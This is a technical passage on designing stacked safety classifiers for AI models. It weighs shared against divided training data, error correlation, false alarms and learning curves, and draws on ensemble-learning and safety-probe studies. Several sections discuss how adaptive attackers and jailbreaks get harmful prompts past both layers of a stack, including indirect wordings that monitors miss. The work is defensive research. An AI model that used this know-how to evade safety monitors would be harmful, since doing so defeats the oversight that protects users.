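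Popov and Littlewood also suggest that when test suites take a lot of work to write but little to run, engineers may do better to share them, running both suites on both programs, even though this makes the programs more alike. In their basic model, debugging only removes faults, so after both suites each program fails on a subset of the inputs it would have failed on after one. The pair therefore can't do worse than if each program had gone through a single suite.

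The same would hold for classifiers if more training examples never turned a catch into a miss. But sometimes they do, because each new example can shift the scores of other inputs across the threshold. Dividing the data can therefore lower the joint miss rate only if at least one classifier trained on half the pool catches harmful cases that both would miss if trained on all of it. Such cases probably lie near the threshold, where a different training sample can easily change the verdict.

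### Different sources and more layers

With a random split, the same inputs are hard for both classifiers, but with separately sourced data they may not be. Suppose that one tenth of harmful inputs are hard for layer A and a different tenth are hard for layer B, and that each layer again misses 41% of its hard inputs and 1% of the rest. Each layer still misses 5% overall, but together they miss only 0.09%, compared with 0.25% for independent layers, and φ is slightly negative, at −0.03. Salako and Strigini credit Littlewood and Miller with showing that different development methods can produce such negative correlations. Separate sourcing doesn't guarantee this result, since two sources may well omit the same attacks.

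With more than two layers, pairwise correlations alone don't determine the joint miss rate. If the layers' misses are independent on each input, the joint miss rate of three layers is the cube of the miss chance, averaged over inputs. In the original example, where a tenth of the inputs are hard, that is 0.69%, or 55 times the 0.0125% from multiplying the three overall miss rates. More layers reduce it further, unless every classifier is certain to miss some inputs, for example because the labeling rules contain a mistake.

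All of these are averages over possible training samples. The misses of a particular pair of classifiers may overlap much more or much less than average, so the developer still has to test the pair.

### False alarms and a fair comparison

Dividing the data may also make the layers' false alarms less correlated, which increases the share of harmless cases the stack blocks when either layer can block a case on its own. Suppose each of two layers flags 1% of harmless cases. If their false alarms have a correlation of 0.6, both layers flag the same 0.6% of harmless cases and the stack blocks 1.4%. If the false alarms are independent, the stack blocks 2.0%.

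Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, and counted a prompt as refused if any safeguard led to a refusal. By that count, 60% of the prompts were refused, compared with 81% if the refusals had been independent, so the safeguards' false alarms overlapped. They note that a safeguard that differs from the others adds more to this count, because it refuses harmless prompts that the others would have let through.

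A fair comparison therefore holds the stack's total false-alarm rate fixed. It should also include a single classifier trained on all the data, with the same total false-alarm rate, because a developer willing to accept more false alarms could lower that classifier's threshold instead of adding a layer.

Suppose each classifier's scores are normally distributed, with equal spread for harmless and harmful cases. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless cases, a classifier trained on 40,000 examples misses 5% of harmful ones, and one trained on 20,000 misses 6%. Suppose also that splitting the data lowers φ to 0.45 at every threshold and makes the false alarms independent.

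| Arrangement | False alarms per layer | Misses per layer | Stack's false alarms | Stack's misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier, all 40,000 | 1.4% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| Two classifiers, same 40,000 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Two classifiers, 20,000 each, same thresholds | 1.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Two classifiers, 20,000 each, higher thresholds | 0.7% | 7.7% | 1.4% | 3.8% |

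With thresholds raised so that it blocks only 1.4% of harmless cases, the split stack misses 3.8% of harmful ones. That is no better than a single classifier trained on all the data and worse than two classifiers that share the pool. At the original thresholds, splitting the data lowers the miss rate from 3.1% to 2.9%, but the stack then blocks 2.0% of harmless cases, and a single classifier allowed that many false alarms would miss only 2.8%. Holding false alarms at 1.4% lowers the break-even correlation from 0.49 to 0.35.

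Unless false alarms are negatively correlated, the split does worst when they are independent. Some harmless prompts, such as a nurse's questions about overdoses, will probably look suspicious to any classifier. If false alarms have the same correlation as misses, 0.45, the thresholds don't need to rise as far, and the split stack misses 3.1%, the same as with shared data. A developer choosing between the two arrangements therefore has to measure how much the classifiers' errors overlap on harmless cases as well as on harmful ones.

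### Cascades that need confirmation

When both layers must flag a case before the stack blocks it, the stack's miss rate is *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> minus the joint miss rate, so overlapping misses reduce it. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an intestinal disease in sheep, uses the equivalent formulas for both rules. The covariance raises the detection rate when both tests must be positive and lowers it when one is enough. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gives the extreme case of two tests that always contradict each other, which detect every sick patient if one positive result is enough and none if both must be positive.

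In the running example, two classifiers trained on the same data miss 10% − 3.1% = 6.9% of harmful cases when both must flag a case to block it. After the data is split, with the same thresholds and a correlation between misses of φ = 0.45, they miss 9.1%. If their misses were independent, they would miss 11.6%. To get back to 6.9%, the split would have to raise φ to 0.84, but it is meant to lower φ.

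Less correlated false alarms do help a cascade. The two classifiers that share their data jointly flag 0.6% of harmless cases. If splitting the data makes joint false alarms rarer, the developer can lower both thresholds until the stack again blocks 0.6% of harmless cases. Assuming normally distributed scores as before, the miss rate is then 7.4% if the false alarms have a correlation of 0.45, which is still worse than 6.9%. If the false alarms are completely independent, the miss rate falls to 1.1%. That last figure is optimistic because each layer would have to flag nearly 8% of harmless cases with no tendency to flag the same ones.

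The result is clearer for a cascade whose first layer has a low threshold. If that layer misses 1% of harmful cases and the second misses 5%, the cascade misses between 5% and 5.95%, unless their misses are negatively correlated. If training on half the data raises the second layer's miss rate to 6%, the cascade must miss at least 6%. At those thresholds, dividing the data raises the cascade's miss rate however the misses overlap, and the developer would do better to train the second layer on all the data.

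### Attackers who adapt

φ describes a particular set of test cases, and attackers don't have to choose their inputs in the same proportions. In the example with a hard tenth, the layers' chances of missing each kind of input stay the same in every row below, and only the mix of inputs changes.

| Hard inputs among all harmful inputs | Each layer's miss rate | φ | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
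| 10% | 5% | 0.30 | 1.7% |
| 50% | 21% | 0.24 | 8.4% |
| 100% | 41% | 0 | 16.8% |

When attackers use only hard inputs, the misses are completely uncorrelated, yet the joint miss rate is ten times as high as in the original test. A low φ therefore does not mean the stack is safe against the inputs attackers will send. At a 16.8% joint miss rate, an attacker who sends ten independently drawn hard inputs has an 84% chance of getting at least one through.

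Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning to pairs of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for attacks. They recommend measuring each detector's miss rate for each type of attack, because attackers control the mix of types. If a detector's chance of missing an attack is about the same for every attack of one type, the two detectors' misses within that type are roughly independent, provided that nothing else links their errors. A developer can then multiply the two detectors' miss rates for each type and use the results to calculate the overall joint miss rate for any mix of attacks, but only if the types are known.

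An adaptive attacker also changes the inputs in response to the stack's verdicts. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that testing the layers separately can't predict the outcome, because an attacker who optimizes one prompt against layer A and another against layer B may beat both layers on the same harmful request, even though each layer would have caught the prompt that beat the other. Running both layers on the same prompts gives the φ in the formula, but only for those prompts. An attacker who works on the assembled stack will look for new prompts that pass both layers, and may succeed more or less often than either test suggests.

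Yang says the correlations in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* describe its test collections, not the worst case, because no attacker adapted to the checks. The break-even correlation has the same limit, since it compares the shares of ordinary harmful cases that get through, while a determined attacker needs only one prompt that gets past both layers. Dividing the training data could make such a prompt harder or easier to find, so a developer who expects adaptive attacks would have to attack both versions of the stack equally hard and compare the results.

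## Ensemble learning experiments: bootstrap samples against disjoint partitions

Researchers have compared shared, resampled and divided training data since the 1990s. Most of them trained small neural networks or decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple tests, and combined the outputs by vote. Their results show how much accuracy real classifiers lose when each trains on only part of a pool, and how much of that loss voting recovers. The experiments don't measure the joint miss rate of a veto stack.

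### Bagging

The usual way to give classifiers different samples of one pool is bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating". *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) starts from an ideal case in which a researcher has many independent training sets of full size, trains a classifier on each and combines their predictions by vote. Bagging imitates these training sets by resampling the only one the researcher has.

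To build a bootstrap sample from the running example's 40,000 labeled exchanges, a developer draws one exchange at random, puts it back, and repeats until the sample has 40,000 entries. The developer trains each classifier on its own bootstrap sample, and all the classifiers then vote on each new prompt.

A bootstrap sample of 40,000 exchanges, drawn with replacement from a pool of 40,000, repeats some exchanges and omits others. Each exchange has a (1 − 1/40,000)<sup>40,000</sup> chance of being omitted, or about 36.8%, so a sample contains about 25,300 distinct exchanges, 63.2% of the pool. Any two samples have about 16,000 exchanges in common, because 0.632² is about 0.40. A bagged classifier is therefore trained without over a third of the pool, yet still shares much of its training data with the others.

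Breiman bagged 50 decision trees on each of seven datasets with 214 to 1,395 examples, and the error was 6% to 43% lower than a single tree's. On a larger set of 15,000 distorted images of letters, bagging reduced the error from 12.6% to 6.4%. Much of the gain requires more than a few classifiers. On one simulated dataset, the error fell from 29.1% with a single tree to 21.8% with ten bagged trees and 19.4% with 25, and adding more hardly helped.

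Nearest-neighbor classifiers give each new case the label of the most similar training example. On six datasets, bagging 100 of them gave exactly the same error as using one. The vote can differ from a single classifier's prediction only if the most similar example is missing from at least half of the bootstrap samples, which rarely happens because each sample has a 63% chance of including it. Breiman concluded that bagging helps unstable methods, such as decision trees and neural networks, whose predictions change a lot when the training data change a little.

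### Disjoint parts against small bags

When a dataset is too big for a computer's memory, full-size bootstrap samples are impractical and each classifier has to learn from a fraction of the data. In *Distributed learning with bagging-like performance* (2002), Chawla, Moore and colleagues tested several ways of choosing those fractions, extending the experiments in their earlier paper *Bagging Is A Small-Data-Set Phenomenon* (2001). They compared disjoint parts with "small bags", samples of the same size drawn with replacement from the whole dataset. The table gives error rates for C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees, averaged over ten rounds that each held out a different tenth of the data for testing.

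| Dataset (examples) | One tree, all data | Four trees, disjoint quarters | Four trees, quarter-size bags | 50 trees, full-size bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoneme (5,404) | 13.5% | 16.8% | 17.3% | 10.9% |
| Satellite images (6,435) | 13.7% | 12.8% | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| Handwritten digits (10,992) | 3.4% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Mammography (11,183) | 1.50% | 1.63% | 1.49% | 1.24% |
| Letters (20,000) | 11.9% | 14.6% | 15.8% | 6.5% |

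Disjoint quarters beat small bags on four of the five datasets, probably because the four quarters include every example in the pool, while four small bags together leave out about 37%. Repeats within a bag seem to matter less, since bags drawn without repeats also did slightly worse than disjoint parts on all five datasets. With small neural networks instead of trees, disjoint quarters had the lower error on two datasets and small bags on three.

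This comparison assumes that no classifier can learn from the whole pool. A developer with 40,000 examples can train every classifier on all of them. For that developer, the result means only that if two classifiers must each learn from 20,000 examples, it is probably better if their training sets don't overlap.

### Committees against one classifier trained on everything

A committee, meaning a group of classifiers that vote, can be more accurate than its members but less accurate than a single classifier trained on all the data. In Chawla and colleagues' largest experiment, a committee outperformed both. The task was to predict which of three structures each amino acid in a protein belongs to, with about 3.6 million training examples. A tree trained on one-eighth of the data was wrong 28.8% of the time, a tree trained on all of it 24.3%, and a committee of eight trees, each trained on a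 different eighth, 20.9%. On a similar dataset of about 227,000 examples, committees trained on 4 to 16 disjoint parts also significantly outperformed one tree trained on all the data.

On the five small datasets in the table, the four-part committee beat the single tree only on the satellite images. Chawla and colleagues report better results for neural networks. Committees of networks were generally no worse than one network trained on all the data, even when the small datasets were divided into eight parts.

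Another experiment on the letters dataset is closer to the case of a developer with two classifiers. Chawla and colleagues split the data in half and trained a tree on each half. They repeated this with new random splits, then combined all the trees' predictions by vote.

| Training data | Trees | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 1 | 11.9% |
| One split into halves | 2 | 16.4% |
| Two different splits | 4 | 10.8% |
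| Three different splits | 6 | 8.8% |
| Five different splits | 10 | 7.7% |
| Full-size bootstrap samples | 100 | 6.2% |

The poor result for two trees trained on separate halves of a pool is little evidence against splitting the data when classifiers are combined by a veto. When two trees disagree there is no majority, so Chawla and colleagues chose whichever of the two predicted classes was larger in the training data. The 26 letters are about equally common, so this was close to picking one tree's answer at random, and the committee's 16.4% error is therefore roughly that of one tree trained on half the data. Under a veto, a harmful case would be caught even if only one of the two classifiers flagged it.

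From the second split on, the training sets are no longer all disjoint, because each half shares about half its examples with each half from any other split. The error still kept falling as the number of trees grew. A developer who can run only two or three classifiers would get little of this improvement.

*COMET* (Basilico, Munson and colleagues, 2011) reports that, in earlier work, ensembles trained on separate parts of a dataset were usually at least as accurate as a single model trained on all of it. One of the studies it cites, by Chan and Stolfo, found that a simple vote is sufficient if each part is big enough to produce accurate trees.

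Basilico and colleagues trained a forest (a large set of randomized trees) on each disjoint block of a dataset and merged the forests. In one experiment, the forests classified web pages as English or not English. The best forest from a single block of a million pages had an error of 6.2%, and merging forests from 200 such blocks lowered it to 5.8%, with almost no improvement after the first 40. In another experiment, which predicted sightings of a common American bird, the error fell from 22.4% with one block of 70,000 records to 21.1% with 14 blocks. They never trained a single forest on all the blocks together, so these results show how much adding data helps, but not how much accuracy is lost by dividing it.

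### Overfitting and the number of classifiers

Two later findings weaken the protein result as evidence for dividing the data. *Learning Ensembles from Bites* (Chawla, Hall and colleagues, 2004) tested pasting small votes on the smaller protein dataset. Breiman had invented this method to train hundreds of classifiers on small samples, or "bites", of perhaps 800 examples each. The bites can be random, but the method is more accurate when each new bite is chosen so that the existing classifiers get about half of its examples wrong. Chawla and colleagues divided the training data into 24 disjoint parts, applied the method within each part, and let all the resulting trees vote.

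The test set contained proteins unrelated to those in the training data. A single tree trained on all 209,529 examples classified 96.7% of its training cases correctly but only 52.2% of the test cases, so it had badly overfitted. Trees trained on bites of 818 examples averaged just under 50% on the test set. Dividing this dataset therefore reduced each tree's accuracy very little, even though the single tree had learned from about 250 times as much data, and voting raised the accuracy to between 66% and 70%. The theory of averaged scores predicts this pattern, because splitting helps when more data do little to make a classifier's scores more stable. A developer whose classifiers still improve noticeably with more examples shouldn't expect the same result.

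In a separate test on the same training data, division saved time but did not make better use of the examples. Running 200 rounds of pasting on 24 parts produced 4,800 trees, which together were more accurate than the 200 trees from 200 rounds on the undivided data. But when Chawla and colleagues compared committees of 1,200 trees each, the one trained on undivided data was significantly more accurate. The divided version needed 4,800 trees to match it, although these took half an hour to train, while the undivided version took six hours.

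Training on small random bites gave a higher error than a single tree on the letters dataset. Each bite contains 800 examples, or only about 30 for each of the 26 letters. Chawla, Hall and colleagues (2002) suspected in *Distributed Pasting of Small Votes* that random bites from a small partition are also too similar to one another to produce diverse classifiers.

Choosing training examples by their difficulty improved accuracy more than random resampling did, even for a stable method. Chawla and colleagues tested naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, on the handwritten digits. A single classifier was 81.1% accurate, bagging gave 81.0%, and random bites gave 81.4%. Bites that favored examples misclassified earlier gave 91.3%.

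### Random and clustered partitions

A developer could also divide a pool by topic, so that each classifier specializes. In *Creating Ensembles of Classifiers*, Chawla, Eschrich and Hall (2001) compared random parts with clusters of similar examples on seven datasets. Clusters gave the lower error on five. On the letter data, divided into two parts, the error was 13.9% with clusters and 16.5% with random halves, compared with 11.9% for one tree trained on everything. On the satellite image data, divided into nine parts, the error was 14.0% with clusters and 12.6% with random parts.

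The comparison changed both how the data was split and how the trees were combined. The trees trained on random parts voted, while in the clustered version each test case went only to the tree whose cluster it most resembled. It's unclear how much of the difference came from the clusters and how much from this routing, especially on letters, where the two voting trees could again settle disagreements only by a tie-break.

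Routing also removes the redundancy that a stack is meant to provide. If one classifier were trained on all the biology examples and another on all the hacking examples, only one would recognize each kind of harm, and a case it missed would probably get through. If either classifier could veto a request, each might also block harmless questions in the field it had never seen.

When the researchers bagged 50 trees within each part, the error on the letters dataset fell to 7.0% for clusters and 9.2% for random halves, both better than the single tree. Across the seven datasets, bagging within clusters significantly beat the single tree on five, and bagging within random parts did so on three. These committees had at least 100 trees, so the improvement again depended on having many classifiers, which would be expensive with language models.

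### Neural networks: different samples or different random seeds

Two runs of C4.5 on the same data produce the same tree, so an ensemble of these trees needs a different sample for each one. Neural networks can all be trained on the same data, because changing the random seed, which determines the starting weights and usually the order of the examples, is enough to produce a different network.

Opitz and Maclin (1999), in *Popular Ensemble Methods*, tested how much bootstrap sampling improves an ensemble beyond varying the starting weights. On 23 datasets, they trained ensembles of 25 small networks, either on bootstrap samples (bagging) or on the full training set with only the starting weights varying (seed-only). Averaged over the datasets, the error was 12.8% for a single network, 11.3% for the seed-only ensemble and 11.0% for the bagged ensemble. Bagging had the lower error on 13 datasets,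 the seed-only ensemble had the lower error on seven, and they tied on three. Varying the seeds alone therefore reduced the average error by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for bagging.

Bagging also lowered the average error of decision trees, from 13.8% to 11.6%, but how much it helped trees on a dataset did not predict how much it helped networks on the same dataset. The correlation between the two relative benefits was −0.11. This is a reason for caution about applying the partition experiments to safety classifiers, since results with one type of model may not hold for another.

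For larger networks, resampling tends to be useless or harmful. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell trained every network on the entire dataset, with random starting weights and example order, and averaged the predicted probabilities. Bagging made the results worse. They suggest this is because each bagged network sees only 63% of the distinct examples, while random starting weights already make the networks differ. They note that Lee and colleagues had independently found the same for accuracy. *Deeply Uncertain* (2020) reports no improvement from adding bagging to this kind of ensemble. According to *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024), bagging can even make the ensemble worse than a single network trained on all the data.

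In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) corrected for the examples missing from each bootstrap sample and still found no benefit over simpler methods. This suggests that the missing examples are not the whole problem, and that different random samples add little useful variety to what different seeds already provide. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) supports this more directly. It separates the uncertainty that a bootstrapped ensemble measures into parts due to randomness in training and to data sampling, and finds in experiments that randomness in training contributes more.

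*Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) objects that Nixon and colleagues tested only small ensembles on problems with little noise, and judged the predictions on one input at a time. A safety stack is also a small ensemble, so their size is less of a problem here. The low noise could matter more, because people often disagree about whether an exchange is harmful, and theory suggests that dividing data helps most when labels are noisy. Opitz and Maclin added artificial noise to four datasets and found that the benefit of an ensemble over a single network generally grew with the noise. But it grew for both seed-only and bagged ensembles, so noise alone doesn't show that a developer needs to divide the data.

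### From votes on common classes to vetoes on rare harms

The bootstrap results are weaker evidence about disjoint halves than they may seem. A bootstrap sample contains more distinct examples than half the pool, so each classifier loses less by not training on the whole pool. Two bootstrap samples also share many examples, unlike disjoint halves. Chawla and colleagues trained neural networks on disjoint parts, but they compared the committees with a single network. Someone who plans to run two classifiers anyway needs to know whether two networks trained on disjoint halves do better than two that were trained on all the data and differ only in their random seeds.

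The classes in most of these datasets are also fairly common, while a safety classifier may have to learn a kind of harm from very few examples. In Chawla and colleagues' mammography dataset, only 260 of 11,183 cases are positive, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be wrong 2.3% of the time. The committee of four neural networks, each trained on a disjoint quarter of the data with fewer than 60 positive cases, was wrong 2.2% of the time. Adding repeated examples to each quarter lowered the error to 1.6%. These overall error rates don't show how many of the mistakes were misses, which matter most to a safety team.

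Pasting small votes had a similar problem on a dataset of forest types with 149,982 training examples but only 670 in the rarest class. When the data was divided into eight parts, each part had about 83 examples of that class, and a random bite of 800 examples would contain three or four. With bites of this size, every ensemble was less accurate than a single tree trained on all the data, which was 93.2% accurate. Larger bites helped, but only the undivided version is reported to have done better than the single tree. Chawla and colleagues think the divided version did worse than the undivided one because its parts had too few examples of the rare classes.

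In a veto stack, a harmful prompt gets through only if every classifier misses it. Splitting the training data could therefore make these joint misses rarer even if it made the classifiers less accurate when they vote. A developer would have to count the joint misses directly, at a fixed false-alarm rate, because a committee's overall error rate doesn't measure them.

Classifiers fine-tuned from one language model also start with nearly identical weights, unlike the members of the deep ensembles in these experiments, which start with independent random weights. Changing the seed may therefore produce less variety among fine-tuned classifiers, leaving more room for different training data to add it. But the shared starting weights may also make fine-tuning so stable that random halves of a pool produce nearly the same classifier, much as resampling did with nearest neighbors. In that case,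 dividing the pool would reduce accuracy somewhat while making the classifiers' errors only slightly more independent.

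## Learning curves: what a safety classifier loses when its training data are halved

The accuracy a classifier loses when trained on half the pool depends on its learning curve, which is its error as a function of the number of training examples. So far we have assumed that halving the running example's 40,000 training examples raises the miss rate from 5% to 6%. Published curves for safety classifiers suggest that the loss varies a lot with the kind of classifier, and that removing every example of one kind can reduce accuracy more than removing half of all the examples.

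### A power law with a floor

Researchers usually describe a learning curve as a power law that levels off:

error(*n*) = floor + *a*·*n*<sup>−*b*</sup>.

The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data from the same source. The exponent *b* measures how steeply the rest of the error falls as training data are added, and *a* sets the size of that part. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) traces the power law to earlier work on images, language and speech.

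Halving the training data multiplies the reducible part of the error, *a*·*n*<sup>−*b*</sup>, by 2<sup>*b*</sup>, because *a*·(*n*/2)<sup>−*b*</sup> = 2<sup>*b*</sup>·*a*·*n*<sup>−*b*</sup>. The floor does not change.

For the running example, suppose the floor is 1% and the other four percentage points shrink with an exponent of 0.3. (These numbers are illustrative.) Then

miss rate(*n*) = 0.01 + 0.04·(40,000/*n*)<sup>0.3</sup>,

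which gives 5% at 40,000 examples, 5.9% at 20,000 and 7.1% at 10,000. The table shows how the exponent changes the cost of a split and the break-even correlation, if the error correlation was 0.6 with shared data.

| *b* | Reducible error multiplied by | Miss rate at 20,000 | Break-even correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 5.3% | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 5.9% | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 6.7% | 0.43 |

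Halving the training data raises the miss rate less when the floor is higher. If the floor made up three of the five percentage points, the miss rate with *b* = 0.3 would rise only to 5.5%. But random halves share the source gaps and labeling mistakes that cause the floor, so a high floor also limits the benefit of splitting the data.

A developer can estimate the exponent by training on 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 examples. Each doubling shrinks the reducible error by the same factor, so the first drop in the miss rate divided by the second is 2<sup>*b*</sup>. In the example, the drops are 1.14 and 0.92 points. Drops this small are hard to measure, because a miss rate of 5% on 1,000 harmful test cases has a standard error of 0.7 points. Testing every classifier on the same cases helps somewhat, but the developer will probably still need several thousand harmful cases.

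### Curves for fine-tuned classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, which learns from synthetic data. The developers wrote a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden topics, had a language model generate examples for each, and fine-tuned other models on those examples. They measured what share of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) the classifiers caught while false alarms stayed within fixed limits.

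Classifiers fine-tuned on larger subsets of the data caught substantially more harmful content. Larger models also did better, as did classifiers whose training examples were augmented in more ways, such as by translating, paraphrasing or disguising them. Sharma and colleagues ran the augmentation experiment on only a quarter of the training text, so a developer with half the data may be able to recover some of the loss by varying the examples more.

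In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) give actual scores for an open model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on random subsets of WildGuardMix, a public dataset, to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of harmful cases that a classifier flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Training examples | Average F1 |
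|---|---|
| 500 | 0.746 |
| 1,000 | 0.780 |
| 2,500 | 0.828 |
| 5,000 | 0.840 |
| Whole training set | 0.841 |

Cutting the training data from 5,000 examples to 2,500 lowered F1 by 0.012, and the curve is nearly flat above that. The steep part of the curve is partly an artifact of training length. Every model in the subset experiment made the same number of passes over its data, so the one with 500 examples took a tenth as many training steps as the one with 5,000. When Sreedhar and colleagues trained a model for 50 passes over 500 examples, its F1 rose to 0.828, the same as a model trained on 2,500 examples with the usual number of passes. A developer who divides a pool should therefore retune the length of training for each half before attributing lost accuracy to the smaller dataset.

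This plateau may not apply to classifiers trained only on labels. Each of these examples came with an explanation written by a much larger model, which probably taught the classifier more than a "harmful" or "harmless" label alone would have.

Explanations may also help a classifier keep improving as its training set grows. *ThinkGuard* (2025) describes a guard trained on written critiques as well as labels. Its lead over a version of Llama Guard 3 fine-tuned on labels alone widened once the training set passed 9,000 examples, well beyond the point where Sreedhar and colleagues' curve leveled off. One possible reason for the difference is the choice of test. *ThinkGuard*'s curve shows results on the dataset that also supplied its training examples, while Sreedhar and colleagues averaged over seven benchmarks, most of them from other sources. More examples from one source may keep improving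 results on that source without helping much elsewhere.

How much a safety classifier loses when its training data are halved also depends on its earlier training. In *Libra*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a safety classifier for Chinese text in two stages, first on about 240,000 synthetic examples and then on about 18,000 harder ones labeled by a stronger model. Enlarging the synthetic set raised accuracy from 83.5% to 86.5%. The synthetic stage helped most when there was little data for the second stage.

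| Second-stage data | Accuracy without the synthetic stage | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest subset | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| All 18,000 | 83.5% | 86.5% |

Cutting the second-stage data to the smallest subset lowered the score by 16 points without the synthetic stage and by only 4 with it. A developer could therefore give two classifiers the same cheap synthetic data and divide only the expensive examples between them. Each would lose less accuracy, but both would learn any mistakes in the synthetic set.

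Comparisons between finished guards are weaker evidence. *TRACE* compares two guards fine-tuned from the same model, one on 1.19 million examples and the other on 2.80 million. The guard trained on more data had a higher F1 on both reasoning traces and final answers, which hints that learning curves can keep rising past a million examples. But the guards may also differ in data quality, labeling and training details, so *TRACE* treats the result as suggestive. *GuardReasoner* (2025) reports that expanding the training data improved detection of harmful prompts, but the expansion combined whole datasets, so both the amount of data and its sources changed.

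### Why a small probe levels off early

Some classifiers stop improving long before they have used all the available data. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe, which scores an exchange with a weighted sum of the protected model's activations. They used about a quarter of their exchange dataset and found that more examples did not improve the probe. This result comes from one probe on one model, but there is good reason to expect the same of other probes.

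A probe has few weights to learn, so chance gaps in the sample soon stop mattering much. More examples can't remove the remaining error, which is bias, because no weighted sum of the model's activations separates every harmful exchange from every harmless one. Fine-tuning changes the activations, so a fine-tuned model can learn distinctions that a probe can't read from the original model. Its error is therefore likely to level off at a lower rate, but it needs more examples to get there.

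Wu and Wei's measurements show the same pattern in two probes of different sizes. They built six datasets with up to a million labels each and trained probes on 20 language models. The smaller probe reads one layer at the last token (the last word or piece of a word). The larger one, which follows Cunningham and colleagues' design, reads every layer at every token. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the smaller probe has 3,584 weights and the larger has 100,352. The smaller probe approached its floor with fewer labels in every family of models, but the larger probe overtook it when there were many labels.

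On a 32-billion-parameter model and a task of telling true statements from false ones, the learning curves of the larger and smaller probes crossed at about 9,100 labels. Dividing a pool of labels can therefore change which design is best. If a pool of 40,000 were split into two halves of 20,000, the larger probe would still work better, but if it were split into five parts of 8,000, the smaller one would.

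Wu and Wei measured error as the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example below a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For the larger probe, they found that a different formula fitted well:

error(*D*) = floor + (0.5 − floor)·*D*<sub>0</sub>/(*D* + *D*<sub>0</sub>).

Here *D* is the number of labels, and *D*<sub>0</sub> is the number at which the probe's error has fallen halfway from chance to its floor. Once *D* is far above *D*<sub>0</sub>, halving the labels almost doubles the reducible error, as in a power law with *b* = 1. By then, though, so little reducible error remains that doubling it may hardly matter. The table applies the fitted values for the smallest and largest models in one family to the sizes in the running example.

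| Parameters of the model the probe reads | *D*<sub>0</sub> | Floor | Error at 40,000 labels | Error at 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8,200 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 72 billion | 240 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.064 |

These values come from the fitted curve, which typically differs from the measurements by 0.017, so the exact loss for the largest model is uncertain, but a probe on a large model seems to lose little at these sizes. A larger model can also make up for having fewer labels. Under Wu and Wei's formula, reaching an error of 0.13 takes 14,900 labels with a model of about 7 billion parameters and 7,230 with one of about 14 billion.

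When a classifier's learning curve is flat, dividing the training data reduces accuracy very little, but it probably also does less to make errors independent. If a probe performs as well on a quarter of the pool as on all of it, its weights probably depend little on which quarter it is trained on. Two probes trained on separate quarters would then miss mostly the same cases.

The developer might gain more by splitting the pool unevenly between a probe and a fine-tuned classifier. If the probe needs only 10,000 of the 40,000 examples, the fine-tuned classifier can train on the other 30,000. On the illustrative curve, its miss rate then rises from 5% to 5.4%, compared with 5.9% after an even split. The labels would have to be separate as well, because two classifiers trained on the same model's scores can learn the same mistakes even if they share no examples. Cunningham and colleagues trained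 their probe on scores from a fine-tuned classifier, although ordinary labels worked about as well.

### Losing a kind of example

Researchers usually measure learning curves on random subsets, which keep every kind of example in roughly the same proportion. Splitting the data by topic or source leaves each classifier with few or no examples of some kinds, which can reduce its accuracy more than having less data overall.

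Sharma and colleagues' second set of classifiers guards only against chemical weapons, so its constitution also lists subjects that the classifiers should let through, such as household chemicals and school chemistry. The researchers retrained the classifiers without the synthetic examples on these subjects but kept a fixed pool of other harmless text. Including the synthetic examples improved robustness to attacks by over 40%.

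Harmless examples probably help a classifier catch harmful ones by allowing a lower threshold. A classifier trained without harmless chemistry will tend to give it high scores, so the developer has to raise the threshold to limit false alarms, which lets more attacks through. Removing the harmless examples also made the training set smaller, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of losing that kind of example from the effect of having less data. But the open guards lost far less when their training data were halved.

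The constitution's harmless examples fell into three groups: harmless chemistry, harmless subjects outside chemistry, and harmful subjects outside chemistry, which these classifiers were supposed to ignore. Leaving out any one group made the classifiers worse, especially the one that reads outputs. No single group mattered most for both classifiers.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) more cleanly separates the effect of the kind of training examples from the effect of their number. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, an open safety classifier, on 450 harmful requests, either repeating each request in its original wording or rewriting it at three levels of directness. The threshold was set in every case to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The second column below covers indirectly worded requests that the protected model would have answered.

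| Fine-tuning data | Indirect harmful requests caught | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | Average catch rate on 24 unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts, both in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 55% |
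| The same, plus 1,350 suspicious-looking harmless prompts | 91% | 2.1% | 44% |

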